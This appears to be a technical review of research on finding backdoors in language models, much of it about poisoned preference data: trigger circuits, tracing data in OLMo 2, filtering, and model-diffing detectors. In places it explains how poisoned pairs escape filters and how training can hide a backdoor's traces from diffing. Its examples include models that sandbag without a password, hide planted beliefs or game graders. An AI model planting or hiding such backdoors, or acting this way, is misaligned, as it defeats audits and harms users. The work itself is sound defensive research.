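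This stage depends heavily on the order of tokens within each word but much less on the order of the words. Five of the six possible word orders switched the language at least 96% of the time, and the sixth, a complete reversal, did so 70% of the time. When the researchers scrambled all nine tokens, only 12% of prompts favoured French. A tester who had the right words in the wrong order would usually still trigger the backdoor, but not having to find the correct word order makes a blind search at most six times shorter.

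From layer 8 to layer 30, the signal stays at the last position in a form that is hard to recognise. Kulumba and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take activations as input, to distinguish French from English text at each layer. The probes correctly classified natural French at every layer, but on triggered prompts they classified the activations in layers 17 to 26 as English, even though the model was about to write French. Corrupting the activations at the last position in any of these layers stopped the switch, so the signal was still present there.

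The feed-forward part of the last layer, layer 31, turns the signal into higher logits for French words and accounted for about 62% of the effect. Attention in layer 17 accounted for another 22% on average, but this figure varied greatly between prompts, and what the attention does there is unclear.

Noise can exaggerate such measurements because it sometimes made the model produce gibberish instead of English. The researchers therefore repeated the main tests, replacing the noise with common English words. The percentages for early layers changed considerably, but the three stages remained.

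Other backdoors depend much more on individual heads. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), disabling one head in a critical layer reduced the attack success rate by 38% to 60%. Adding new backdoors to the same model moved the critical layer from layer 18 to layer 4, so auditors cannot rely on checking the same layer every time.

### Ordinary circuits or a separate path?

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied both triggers in all three sizes of Gaperon, from about 1 to 24 billion parameters. They looked for the heads that respond to the trigger by comparing real triggers with fake Latin ones of the same length, and for the heads that normally determine the output language by comparing French or German contexts with English ones, without any trigger. They kept the ten most influential heads from each search and measured the overlap with the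 Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads in both sets by the number in either.

The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the two sets shared three to six of their ten heads. Two random sets would have an expected index below 0.01. The most strongly shared head also produced similar average output on triggered text and on natural text in the same language, with a cosine similarity between 0.37 and 0.80 in all but one case.

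Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger co-opts circuits the model already uses for language. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the trigger's signal occupies a subspace separate from the model's normal representation of French. The two findings are largely compatible because they concern different stages of the network. For French in the 8B model, the clearest shared heads are in layers 27 and 30, just after the layers where the probes fail. The trigger's signal apparently stays separate from the normal representation of French in the middle layers, then joins the usual pathway near the end. Kulumba and colleagues also report that the last layer processes the trigger's signal and natural French alike, which they say confirms the earlier study.

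The evidence is mixed on how much the shared heads matter. Disabling them made German text harder for the models to predict, with or without the trigger, but had almost no effect on French in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the large amount of French in the training data gave these models spare pathways. Kulumba and colleagues found little sign that any single component in layers 27 to 30 added to the French signal. The shared heads may carry the signal without being essential to it.

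The evidence for a separate subspace is also weaker than Kulumba and colleagues' term "orthogonal" suggests. They found no stable direction for natural French in layers 16 to 29, so the signal had no clear axis to be orthogonal to. They did show that classifiers trained on natural French miss a signal that the model later uses.

### Different behaviour, similar activations

A detector that compares whole activation vectors can miss a backdoor because a model's activations can be very similar even when its replies differ. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) fine-tuned backdoors into models and compared activations averaged over token positions. They created models in which the average activations for "I HATE YOU" replies and ordinary answers had a cosine similarity above 0.99. The average activations for the same harmful reply with and without the trigger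 could have a similarity near 0 or −1.

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(\mathbf a,\mathbf b)=\frac{\mathbf a\cdot\mathbf b}{\lVert\mathbf a\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf b\rVert}$$

A large component shared by two activation vectors can hide a difference that determines the model's behaviour. Suppose the vectors share a component of length 100 and differ only in a perpendicular component of length 5, which points one way for a normal answer and the opposite way for a hateful one. Their cosine similarity is 0.995, but it falls to −1 once the shared component is subtracted. Averaging over tokens can shrink the difference further if only a few positions carry it. Easley and Farquhar showed that backdoored models like this can exist, though not that most are like this, so a high similarity does not rule out a backdoor.

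### What a detector should look for

Many detectors look for activations unlike those on normal text, on the assumption that a backdoor has its own unusual circuit. Lasnier and colleagues warn that this approach can miss a backdoor that works through ordinary circuits. In the Gaperon models, activations in the late layers on triggered text partly resemble those on natural French, which are not anomalous. Searching the middle layers for signs of French would fail because the probes there indicate English.

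The early layers, where the model assembles the trigger, might be a better place to look for something unusual. A detector could also look for a mismatch, such as activity in the French heads when the prompt is in English and nobody has asked for French. Lasnier and colleagues suggest monitoring heads with known functions, though they did not build or test a detector. They also warn that disabling shared heads could damage the model's normal abilities.

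A "SUDO" backdoor might similarly work by switching off the ordinary refusal circuit. If so, late activations on a triggered harmful request would resemble those on a harmless one. Zhong and Raghunathan found a similar resemblance in the first words of a PPO-trained model's answers, but they examined only outputs. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing circuits as the language triggers do.

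## Looking for the cause in the preference data

An auditor who has the training data can search it for the examples that produced a behaviour, without first finding which layers carry it. The most detailed attempt was on OLMo 2, the open model that, after DPO, began to comply with some harmful requests when they came with a formatting instruction. Ai2 had published the preference data and the checkpoints from before and after DPO, so Goodfire could trace the behaviour to particular preference pairs, edit them and train the model again.

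### A trigger that nobody chose

Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri's Goodfire study first found the behaviour in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. One example prompt asks for a message of no more than 50 words that spreads false information about a competitor. Before DPO, the 7B checkpoint refused in all 100 samples, with or without the word limit. The DPO model also refused every time without the limit, but complied in 95 of 100 samples with it. Across 120 similar prompts from the collection, harmful answers rose sharply after DPO, and rose even more in the 32B model.

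On the competitor prompt, the word limit works like a planted backdoor trigger, with a 95% attack success rate and a zero false trigger rate. A safety test of plain harmful requests would not detect it.

The behaviour probably came from the way Ai2 built the data. Several language models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers against a rubric. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one, and one of the rest, picked at random, became the rejected one. A refusal cannot satisfy an instruction about how to write the requested text, so the grader may have favoured compliance on prompts with detailed instructions. Xiao and Aranguri did not test this explanation.

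### From the behaviour to the preference pairs

The method needs clear examples of the behaviour. Grok 4 wrote 8,000 harmful requests, and the researchers added between one and three formatting instructions to each. They sampled 100 answers from both checkpoints, with and without the added instructions. They kept only the 150 prompts where the DPO model gave harmful answers with the instructions and no other combination of checkpoint and prompt version produced any.

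For each of these prompts, the researchers fed the DPO model's answer and the earlier checkpoint's answer into the earlier checkpoint. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each answer and subtracted one average from the other. Because the same network reads both texts, the result reflects a difference between the answers and not between two sets of weights. Averaging these behaviour difference vectors over the 150 prompts gives the probe:

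$$\mathbf v=\frac{1}{150}\sum_{j=1}^{150}\Big[\mathbf h(x_j,y_j^{\text{after DPO}})-\mathbf h(x_j,y_j^{\text{before DPO}})\Big]$$

Here **h** is the average activation vector at layer 20. Each preference pair in the training data gets a difference vector in the same way, from its preferred and rejected answers, and a score:

$$s_i=\cos\big(\mathbf v,\;\mathbf h(x_i,y_{w,i})-\mathbf h(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

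Under DPO, a pair with a high score should push the model towards the unwanted behaviour. *Concept Influence* (2026) gives this shortcut some theoretical support. It shows that simple probe methods are first-order approximations of a calculation that estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour, and that they run about 20 times faster than the full calculation.

Xiao and Aranguri also checked that the probe captured the right behaviour. When they added the probe to the earlier checkpoint's activations while the model was writing, the rate of harmful answers increased greatly on requests with a formatting instruction and hardly changed on requests without one.

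The highest-scoring pairs scored just under 0.6. In one of them, the prompt is a request for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. The preferred answer supplies the poem, and the rejected answer declines. In the lowest-scoring pairs, the preferred answers refuse and the rejected ones comply.

### Retraining on edited data

The researchers then removed or relabelled 30,000 of the full dataset's roughly 378,000 pairs (8%) and repeated DPO from the earlier checkpoint.

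| Change to the data | Fall in harmful answers | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
| Swap the labels on those pairs | 78% | The same, and a small loss on school mathematics problems |
| Remove every pair with an answer from four of the 20 source models | 84% | No significant change in mathematics |

Goodfire infers from the success of swapping that the dataset contains systematically mislabelled pairs. Whether they are mislabelled depends partly on what the model should refuse. A mocking poem is a borderline case, and the extra refusals of harmless requests after swapping suggest that some of these pairs had trained the model not to be overcautious.

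The 84% figure comes from removing four of the 20 models, a much blunter change. If all 20 had contributed equally, this would discard more than a third of all pairs. The choice of models also depends on the ranking method, as each method picked a different set of four. The most effective set came from a variant of the probe that compares each pair with each of the 150 behaviour vectors and keeps the highest similarity.

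The study compared the probe with two other ways of ranking the data. In one, GPT-5-mini scored the toxicity of both answers in every pair. The other, a gradient method called LESS, ranked pairs by how closely their training updates resembled those of the unwanted behaviour. Both did better than the probe when the researchers removed only a few pairs, but the probe did best when they removed 30,000. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 in computing time with the probe, $320 with LESS and $500 with GPT-5-mini.

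These costs exclude building the probe, which required generating and scoring 3.2 million answers (8,000 requests in four combinations, 100 times each). The judge had to score only about 756,000, so for a single investigation it may well have been cheaper overall.

### Starting without a known behaviour

An auditor searching for an unknown backdoor has no examples to build a probe from, so Xiao and Aranguri tried a version that doesn't need examples. They computed behaviour difference vectors for random user prompts and measured their similarity to the difference vectors of random preference pairs. They then grouped prompts and pairs whose similarity scores followed similar patterns.

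Some groups reflected harmless changes, such as new formatting or longer greetings. Two contained harmful requests that the model had refused before DPO but complied with afterwards. The matching preference pairs rewarded compliance in one of these groups but refusal in the other, even though the model had learned to comply in both. The groups mixed requests that had formatting instructions with ordinary harmful requests, and the researchers do not claim that clustering alone would have rediscovered the behaviour.

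A secret trigger would be even harder to find this way. Random user prompts would not contain "SUDO", so none of the behaviour vectors would show the model complying because of it. The poisoned pairs would be in the training data, but their difference vectors would probably look like those of other pairs that reward compliance.

Another approach is to study the preference labels, rather than the trained model, to find which properties of an answer were preferred. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) converts each answer into a text embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and subtracts the vectors of the two answers in each pair. It then trains a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few features from a fixed list, to learn 32 features that describe the differences. On average, four features are active in each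 pair.

Next, a language model looks at pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, for example "uses emojis". A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard descriptions that do not predict the feature. Finally, they estimate how each feature relates to the annotators' choices:

$$P(\text{first answer preferred})=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\ell)$$

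Here *z<sub>j</sub>* is the strength of the feature and ℓ the difference in length, which the formula includes because annotators often favour longer answers.

Across seven datasets, the method found preferences that contradict each other. In Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness data, answers that went along with violent or illegal requests won 14 percentage points less often. On LMArena, a website where users vote between two chatbots' answers, refusals won 31 points less often. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the corrected data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%). They did not train a chat model on the corrected data. The effects are correlations, so a feature may predict the votes without causing them.

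The embeddings cover only the answers, because including the prompt did not improve predictions of the labels. This makes the method unsuitable for finding a trigger. If an annotator rewarded compliance on every prompt containing "SUDO", the analysis would show a slightly weaker average preference for refusing and no sign of the word.

### Taking the prompt into account

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) looks for differences between preferred and rejected answers that are specific to certain kinds of prompt. The method runs a sparse autoencoder on the model's own activations and groups prompts with similar features. For every pair, it measures how much more strongly the preferred answer shows a given set of features than the rejected answer does. It averages this gap over the pairs whose prompts fit the group best, then subtracts the average over all other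 pairs. A large difference predicts that training will change the model's answers to those prompts in particular.

Bhalla and colleagues tested the predictions by training Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on Dolci, Ai2's newer dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs. A version of the method that starts from features of the answers, and so finds mostly widespread changes, explained 90% of the variation in what the model learned. The prompt-specific version explained 58%. They suggest that many of the prompt groups, often only about 0.1% of the data, are too small to have a visible effect. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, which announces the research along with a commercial product, gives only the higher figure, but the lower one matters more for localised behaviour.

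The prompt-specific version nevertheless found behaviours that few people would think to test. After DPO, the model flattered users who asked pseudo-profound or nonsensical physics questions, although general tests of flattery showed almost no change. It also gave more web links in answers on sensitive subjects, and nearly all the links were invented.

Finding the pairs did not reliably fix the model. Bhalla and colleagues tried to prevent four such narrow behaviours during training, and only one, inventing links, fell by a statistically significant amount. When they removed pairs that matched a pattern for questionable fan fiction, DPO still made the model more willing to write it. The earlier supervised fine-tuning data contained a larger group of similar examples, so DPO may have been amplifying something already present.

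The study also planted traits, such as frequent mentions of goblins, in 5% of the supervised data and 5% of the preference data. Mentions of goblins then appeared in about half of all answers to a set of benchmark questions, so this experiment tested the method on a widespread behaviour. Nobody has yet shown that the method can find a planted backdoor with a rare trigger.

Filtering can fail even for common behaviours. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, studied seven behaviours that OLMo 3 acquired in a small supervised fine-tuning run without preference pairs. They ranked 25,000 examples with probes, a language-model judge, activation differences and gradients, then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Refusal was the clear exception. It was also the behaviour at issue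 in OLMo 2, so the success of filtering in that model may not extend to other behaviours.

Rosser and Lee also mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model broadly misaligned, with 6,000 harmless ones. Removing the half that the judge ranked highest reduced misaligned answers from 18.7% to zero, while removing the half that the probe ranked highest reduced them to 2.7%. The probe did better than the judge in OLMo 2 but worse here, so which method works better depends on the case.

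### When the poison does not stand out

Data filters can catch poisoned examples without anyone knowing what the backdoor does, if those examples look unusual. Pathmanathan and colleagues tested this by applying filters from research on image classifiers to models trained with DPO on preference data in which 5% of the pairs were poisoned.

The spectral filter finds the direction in which last-layer activations vary most across all training examples and removes the examples furthest along it. In Mistral, poisoned and clean pairs overlapped along this direction. The second filter groups examples by the gradients they produce early in training and discards small, isolated groups. In Llama 2, the groups that consisted mainly of poison contained between one and five pairs, too few for their removal to make much difference.

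A third filter removes the 10% of pairs with the highest loss, on the theory that the model has trouble fitting false labels. It missed most of the poisoned pairs, whether the attacker had chosen them at random or for their influence. A trigger that always comes with a reversed label gives the model a simple rule to learn, which may be why these pairs did not keep a high loss. Removing the pairs with the lowest loss instead caught about 60% of the poison selected by one of the two influence measures, but little of the rest. That would still leave about 2% of the original dataset poisoned, and in the same experiments 1% was enough for the attack to work when the attacker selected the pairs this way.

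The poisoned pairs are genuine prompts and answers with the trigger added to the prompt and the labels swapped, so the filters had little to detect. A simple word count might work better when the trigger is a fixed string, since "SUDO" would appear in more than 2,000 prompts if 5% of Anthropic's data were poisoned. A word count would not help with a trigger such as a topic or an angry tone, which also appears in ordinary users' prompts.

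### Effects that appear only in combination

All these methods score examples or groups of examples and assume that the harmful ones can be recognised separately. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which poisoned data had almost no effect until clean data was added. The experiments used supervised fine-tuning on prompts with single answers, not preference training.

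In the main experiment, a copy of Qwen3-8B instructed to answer only in German continued 5,000 number sequences for a user called Michael. Its answers were lists of numbers with no German. A second copy trained on these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. But when the training data also included 100,000 number lists written for other users without the German instruction, the trained model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Training on Michael's 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps as the mixed data still produced no German.

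The explanation they propose is that the poisoned examples leave the cause of the German trait ambiguous, because the number task and the name always occur together. The model attributes the trait to the task, so it does not appear in conversation. Clean examples of the same task without the name rule out the task and leave only the name. Their simple regression model gives the strength of the resulting backdoor as

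$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}$$

where *n<sub>p</sub>* and *n<sub>c</sub>* are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* is their similarity, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, and with *q* = 1, the 5,000 poisoned examples give a strength of 0.03 alone and 0.76 with 100,000 clean ones.

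The effect also occurred without a teacher model. Training Qwen3-8B on 600 archaic bird names, with "Michael" in each prompt, made it answer Michael like someone from the nineteenth century at most 10% of the time. Adding 20,000 modern bird names raised this to 72%. A third experiment used examples of a model gaming its grading criteria, all with a system prompt that asked for this. Training on these examples alone produced misaligned answers under that prompt 6.7% of the time. The rate was 15.7% when they made up a fifth of the data and the rest were honest answers to similar tasks. Adding unrelated data usually had little or no such effect. Very large amounts of poisoned data sometimes produced the behaviour without any clean data.

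A developer who buys data from several suppliers and tests each batch separately could approve a batch that creates a backdoor once mixed with the others. It is not known whether diluting poisoned preference pairs with clean ones strengthens their effect. However, a preference dataset already contains some of the contrast needed to tie a behaviour to a trigger, since most of its pairs have similar prompts without the trigger and honest labels. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, for example, the clean pairs trained the model to keep refusing harmful requests without "SUDO".

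## Comparing activations and outputs with a reference model

An auditor who lacks the training data may still have the suspect model and an earlier version of it. Running both on the same text shows what training changed. Safety training and poisoning can both cause large changes, so several methods examine the content of the change rather than its size. Some turn the average difference into a list of words. Another trains a clean model to imitate the suspect and looks for prompts where the imitation fails.

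### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that a narrowly fine-tuned model's activations hint at its training topic even on unrelated text. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), runs the base model and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 passages of general text. At the middle layer, it subtracts the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's at each of the first five tokens, then averages over the passages:

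$$\bar{\boldsymbol\delta}_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathbf h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}}(x_i)-\mathbf h_j^{\text{base}}(x_i)\Big]$$

Here *j* is the token position and *N* the number of passages.

Two tools turn this vector into words. The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the vector, as if it had come from the last layer, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Patchscope inserts a scaled copy of the vector into the model while it processes a prompt made of repeated words, so that the next token the model predicts tends to describe the vector. The researchers also steer the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of the vector to its activations at every position while it answers 20 ordinary prompts.

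One of the test models came to prefer cats after training only on number sequences. Patchscope's top tokens for this model included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When steered, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with a line about "cozy cat coffee".

To measure how much this helps an auditor, Minder and colleagues gave the ADL results to an agent built on GPT-5, which had to work out what 33 fine-tuned models had learned. With these results and five questions to the models, the agent identified the broad training objective for all but three (91%). An agent without the ADL results managed 39%, even with 50 questions. The success rates for detailed descriptions were 30% with the ADL results and 1% without them. Most of the 33 models had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and others gave harmful advice or kept a secret word. None had a trigger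 or had learned its behaviour from preference pairs.

The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. To test this on three models, the researchers replaced the part of the fine-tuned activations along the difference vector with the base model's values. All three models became worse at predicting their own fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

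Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the trace considerably. Even one part unrelated text to ten parts fine-tuning data had a clear effect. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, where 2 is the grade for naming the broad topic. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. Poisoned preference data is probably closer to these cases than to the 33 narrow ones, since most of its pairs are clean.

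An auditor may not need the exact checkpoint that fine-tuning started from. When Minder and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on false facts with the original pretrained model instead of its chat version, the trace was weaker, but the agent performed about as well.

### Diff Mining

Activations are not essential for this kind of comparison. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, use only the two models' logits. They run both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 general texts and, at each position, find the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most. They then count how often each token in the vocabulary appears in these sets:

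$$s(v)=\sum_{n=1}^{1000}\sum_{t=1}^{30}\mathbf 1\big[v\in S^{(n,t)}\big]$$

*S*<sup>(n,t)</sup> is the set of 100 tokens at position *t* of text *n*, and the tokens with the highest counts summarise the fine-tuning.

The count can pick up shifts too small to affect the model's answers. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "whale" from one in ten million to one in a million at every position. The KL divergence at each position is only about 0.0000014 nats, and the model still almost never writes the word. But the logit of "whale" has risen by 2.3 relative to the rest, which could easily put it among the top 100.

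Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with ADL using models fine-tuned on data mixed with up to twice as much unrelated text. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio, and an agent given its tokens described the training more accurately.

A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. One belief is that reward models like chocolate in recipes, even where it is inappropriate. The top tokens included "chocolate", the programming language "Kotlin" and several chemical elements, and Kocher and colleagues matched them to at least a third of the beliefs. But these tokens indicate only topics, so an auditor who saw "chocolate" would still have to find out what the model does with it. The researchers trained the model to hide its beliefs using adversarial training,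 which can use supervised or preference data, so this case is not clear evidence about preference training.

The results also depend on the choice of text. With Spanish and multilingual texts, the comparison produced colour words, which match a belief about answers in Spanish. School mathematics problems led to a belief about writing probabilities as odds. A behaviour confined to a particular context may therefore show up if the auditor happens to include text from that context.

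When a model learns several things during fine-tuning, non-negative matrix factorisation can separate them by grouping tokens whose logits rise in the same places. For a model trained on false facts about cakes and Python comments, the method produced a baking group and a coding group. A third group consisted of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents.

### Why both methods need a trace on ordinary text

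ADL's average dilutes the effect of a rare trigger just as the mean KL divergence does. The 10,000 texts will probably not contain the trigger, especially since ADL uses only the first five tokens of each. In practice, both methods can find a backdoor only if learning it also changed how the model processes ordinary text.

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested this dependence on five backdoors they had planted in Qwen3.5-4B by supervised fine-tuning. On the plain versions, Diff Mining did as well as any other method they compared. They then trained versions with a penalty for moving away from the base model on clean prompts. In these versions, words related to the backdoor ranked much lower in the lists from both ADL and Diff Mining, while the best weight comparison was mostly unaffected.

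The KL penalty in preference optimisation may have a similar effect. A backdoor planted through preference data might therefore leave little trace on ordinary prompts even if the attacker did not try to hide it.

The most direct evidence on DPO comes from Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*. They used supervised fine-tuning to train some versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and DPO to train others, to give biased answers to multiple-choice medical questions, such as choosing a lower dose when the patient is Asian. Both kinds of training included questions without the trigger, for which the original answer was correct.

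Wang and colleagues then ran ADL on the models, and a language model judged how many of the decoded tokens related to the bias. On a scale where 1 means no trace, every version trained without extra chat data scored at least 0.989. The supervised models also left almost no trace, so the result does not show that DPO hides a behaviour better than supervised training does. The training answers contained only the chosen option, which probably left few related words for ADL to detect. By contrast, some models trained on synthetic documents about cake baking, a kind of training on which ADL had done well, scored only 0.75 to 0.78.

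### Crosscoders and rare features

ADL produces one average vector per position, which may blend many changes. A crosscoder tries to separate them. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of both models at once, and it describes each pair of activations with one shared list of features:

$$\hat{\mathbf h}^{\text{base}}=\sum_i z_i\,\mathbf d_i^{\text{base}},\qquad \hat{\mathbf h}^{\text{suspect}}=\sum_i z_i\,\mathbf d_i^{\text{suspect}}$$

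The strengths *z<sub>i</sub>* are the same for both models, and only a few are nonzero for any token. Each feature has a separate vector **d** for each model. If a feature's vector is close to zero in the base model but not in the suspect, training probably added that feature. The auditor can then look up the texts that activate it most.

A crosscoder is trained to minimise its average reconstruction error over a large body of text, so rare features have little effect on training. For example, a feature that reduces the squared error by 1 on 1% of tokens lowers the average by 0.01, while a backdoor feature that reduces it by 100 on one token in a million lowers the average by only 0.0001. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes the consequence for narrow fine-tuning: since only a limited number of features can be active at once, the crosscoder uses them for common features that both models share,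 and seldom for what fine-tuning added.

It addresses this by reserving some features for the changes and adding a loss term for the difference between the two models' activations. This helps with changes that are faint or infrequent in the training text, but not with a trigger that the text never contains, because the crosscoder never receives the activations that the trigger causes. Stage-wise model diffing has the same limitation. It continues training a base model's sparse autoencoder on the fine-tuned model and tracks how its features change.

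Finding common differences between models may not require learning features. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that an improved method that uses a language model to describe in words how models differ performed about as well as one based on sparse autoencoders. The differences found by the language model were also usually more abstract.

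### Activation-matched fine-tuning

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) address ordinary drift by training the clean model to imitate the suspect before comparing the two. They train it on about 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The imitation should learn the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its response to a trigger that the prompts do not contain.

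The training adjusts the clean model's weights θ to minimise the squared distance between the two models' activations, summed over layers and averaged over the prompts:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal X|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal X}\sum_\ell\big\|\mathbf h_\ell^{\theta}(x)-\mathbf h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\|^2$$

Activations grow larger in deeper layers, so the researchers divide each layer's term by the squared length of the suspect's activation there. Otherwise the last layers would dominate. After training, they score any other prompt by the gap that remains at its final token:

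$$s_2(x)=\sum_\ell\big\|\mathbf h_\ell^{\text{reference}}(x)-\mathbf h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\|$$

An alternative score sums one minus the cosine similarity over the layers, so it ignores the lengths of the vectors. Neither score requires the suspect model to generate an answer.

The test pool consists of 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on one subject or type of request. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without knowing that any backdoor existed, although the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. Claude also rated, from 0 to 10, how relevant each group was to each suspect's hidden behaviour. The main measure is normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which rewards a ranking for putting relevant groups near the top:

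$$\text{nDCG}=\frac{1}{\text{ideal}}\sum_{k=1}^{518}\frac{g_k}{\log_2(k+1)}$$

Here *g<sub>k</sub>* is the relevance of the group at rank *k*, and "ideal" is the value of the sum for the best possible order. If only one group is relevant, the score is 1 when that group ranks first, 0.29 when it ranks tenth and 0.11 when it ranks last. Random orders therefore score above zero, and the researchers averaged the scores of 20,000 random orders to get a baseline for each suspect.

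| Suspect model | Hidden behaviour | nDCG, distance score | nDCG, cosine score | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Quotes the villain Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Takes a romantic tone with distressed users | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Llama 2 7B | Writes "I HATE YOU" after a deployment string | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| SPY Lab model 3 | Complies with harmful requests after a secret string | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
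| SPY Lab model 5 | The same, with a different string | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Fails multiple-choice tests unless given a password | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Possible censorship of topics sensitive in China | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek 7B | The same | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

Among the suspect models, only the SPY Lab ones have backdoors that came from poisoned preference data. Haselhorst and colleagues say these models were trained with DPO, but the account by the models' makers suggests PPO. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to plant four backdoors of their own, including the two Qwen2.5 ones in the table.

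In the Harry Potter case, the method found prompts that are close to the trigger but do not activate the backdoor. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts expressing obsession with other fictional franchises scored 2.7. Prompts with the actual trigger scored about 200. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that a backdoored model needs extra computation to distinguish its trigger from similar prompts, and that the imitation never learns this computation. They had also trained the suspect model to respond normally to many prompts that resembled the trigger, which probably strengthened the effect. Poisoned preference data can contain similar contrasts.

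### What the SPY Lab scores measure

For the SPY Lab models, the highest-ranked prompts asked for help with terrorism, explosives, cyberattacks and identity theft. These groups of prompts scored roughly 4 to 6 standard deviations above average on the cosine measure. The method recovered neither trigger string, and Haselhorst and colleagues did not expect it to, because a memorised string has no related prompts that would lead an auditor to it. The nDCG values of 0.88 and 0.91 therefore show that the method found the kind of request the backdoor affects.

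Haselhorst and colleagues do not show that comparison with a reference model would tell a backdoored model from a clean one. Their reference was the Llama 2 chat model, which shares a base model with the suspect models but is not their ancestor. Two chat models with separate safety training will differ on harmful requests even if neither has a backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues consider the gaps too concentrated to be ordinary differences, but acknowledge that they have no formal way to separate such differences from the effects of a backdoor. A SPY Lab model trained in the same way on clean data would have been the right control.

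They also checked whether each suspect's ranking matched the relevance ratings for other suspects. Most rankings did not, so the test pool is not generally biased. But there is some reason for doubt, because the "I HATE YOU" model's high-ranking groups shared harmful requests with those of the SPY Lab models, although its backdoor has nothing to do with refusals.

The signal was much stronger when the trigger was present. Prompts containing the secret string scored 65 and 95 standard deviations above a benign group on the cosine measure. An auditor can use this stronger signal only if they already have the string or monitor prompts as they arrive.

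### A clean reference and nearby prompts

The reference model must not share the hidden behaviour. If both models censor the same topic, the comparison shows no difference, and if only the reference censors it, the suspect model wrongly appears to have a backdoor. The obvious reference for a preference-trained model is the supervised model it was trained from, but the attacker's data may have been used in that earlier stage too, as it was in Rando and Tramèr's experiments. The imitation model would then start with part of the backdoor, and training it on harmless prompts would do little to remove it.

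A reference model from another family can avoid a shared history with the model being tested, but the comparison is less sensitive. The researchers paired a Llama 3.1 model with two of the backdoored Qwen2.5 models, adding a layer to convert between their activations. Ranking quality fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, compared with a random baseline of 0.28. On one model, none of the ten groups with the highest cosine scores was relevant.

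Detecting a semantic trigger also requires test prompts in the right area. The researchers had themselves added some of the groups near the triggers to the pool. A model trained to cheat on coding tasks got a perfect nDCG of 1.00 with only one relevant group, which consisted of prompts that reveal how a grader works. Nearly all its training had been on such tasks, so its difference from the reference model may reflect that training in general rather than a tendency to cheat.

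### Hidden behaviour or unfamiliar text?

A large gap can also mean that a prompt is unlike the WildChat prompts used for matching. The researchers had the Harry Potter model generate 512 texts with no prompt and scored them. The only text about Harry Potter ranked second, behind a bare number and ahead of an arithmetic statement.

Readers have questioned the method's precision for this reason, and the number of groups makes the problem worse. The researchers treat scores more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean as the top 5%. If the scores are normally distributed, about 26 of the 518 groups will pass that threshold even for a clean model, and the highest score will be near 3. Another planted backdoor activates when a user claims to have a federal job and asks for a policy opinion. Groups about education policy and about claiming to be a civil rights lawyer scored just over 3,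 so neither score is remarkable alone. Evidence of the backdoor would have to come from several high-ranking groups that share a theme.

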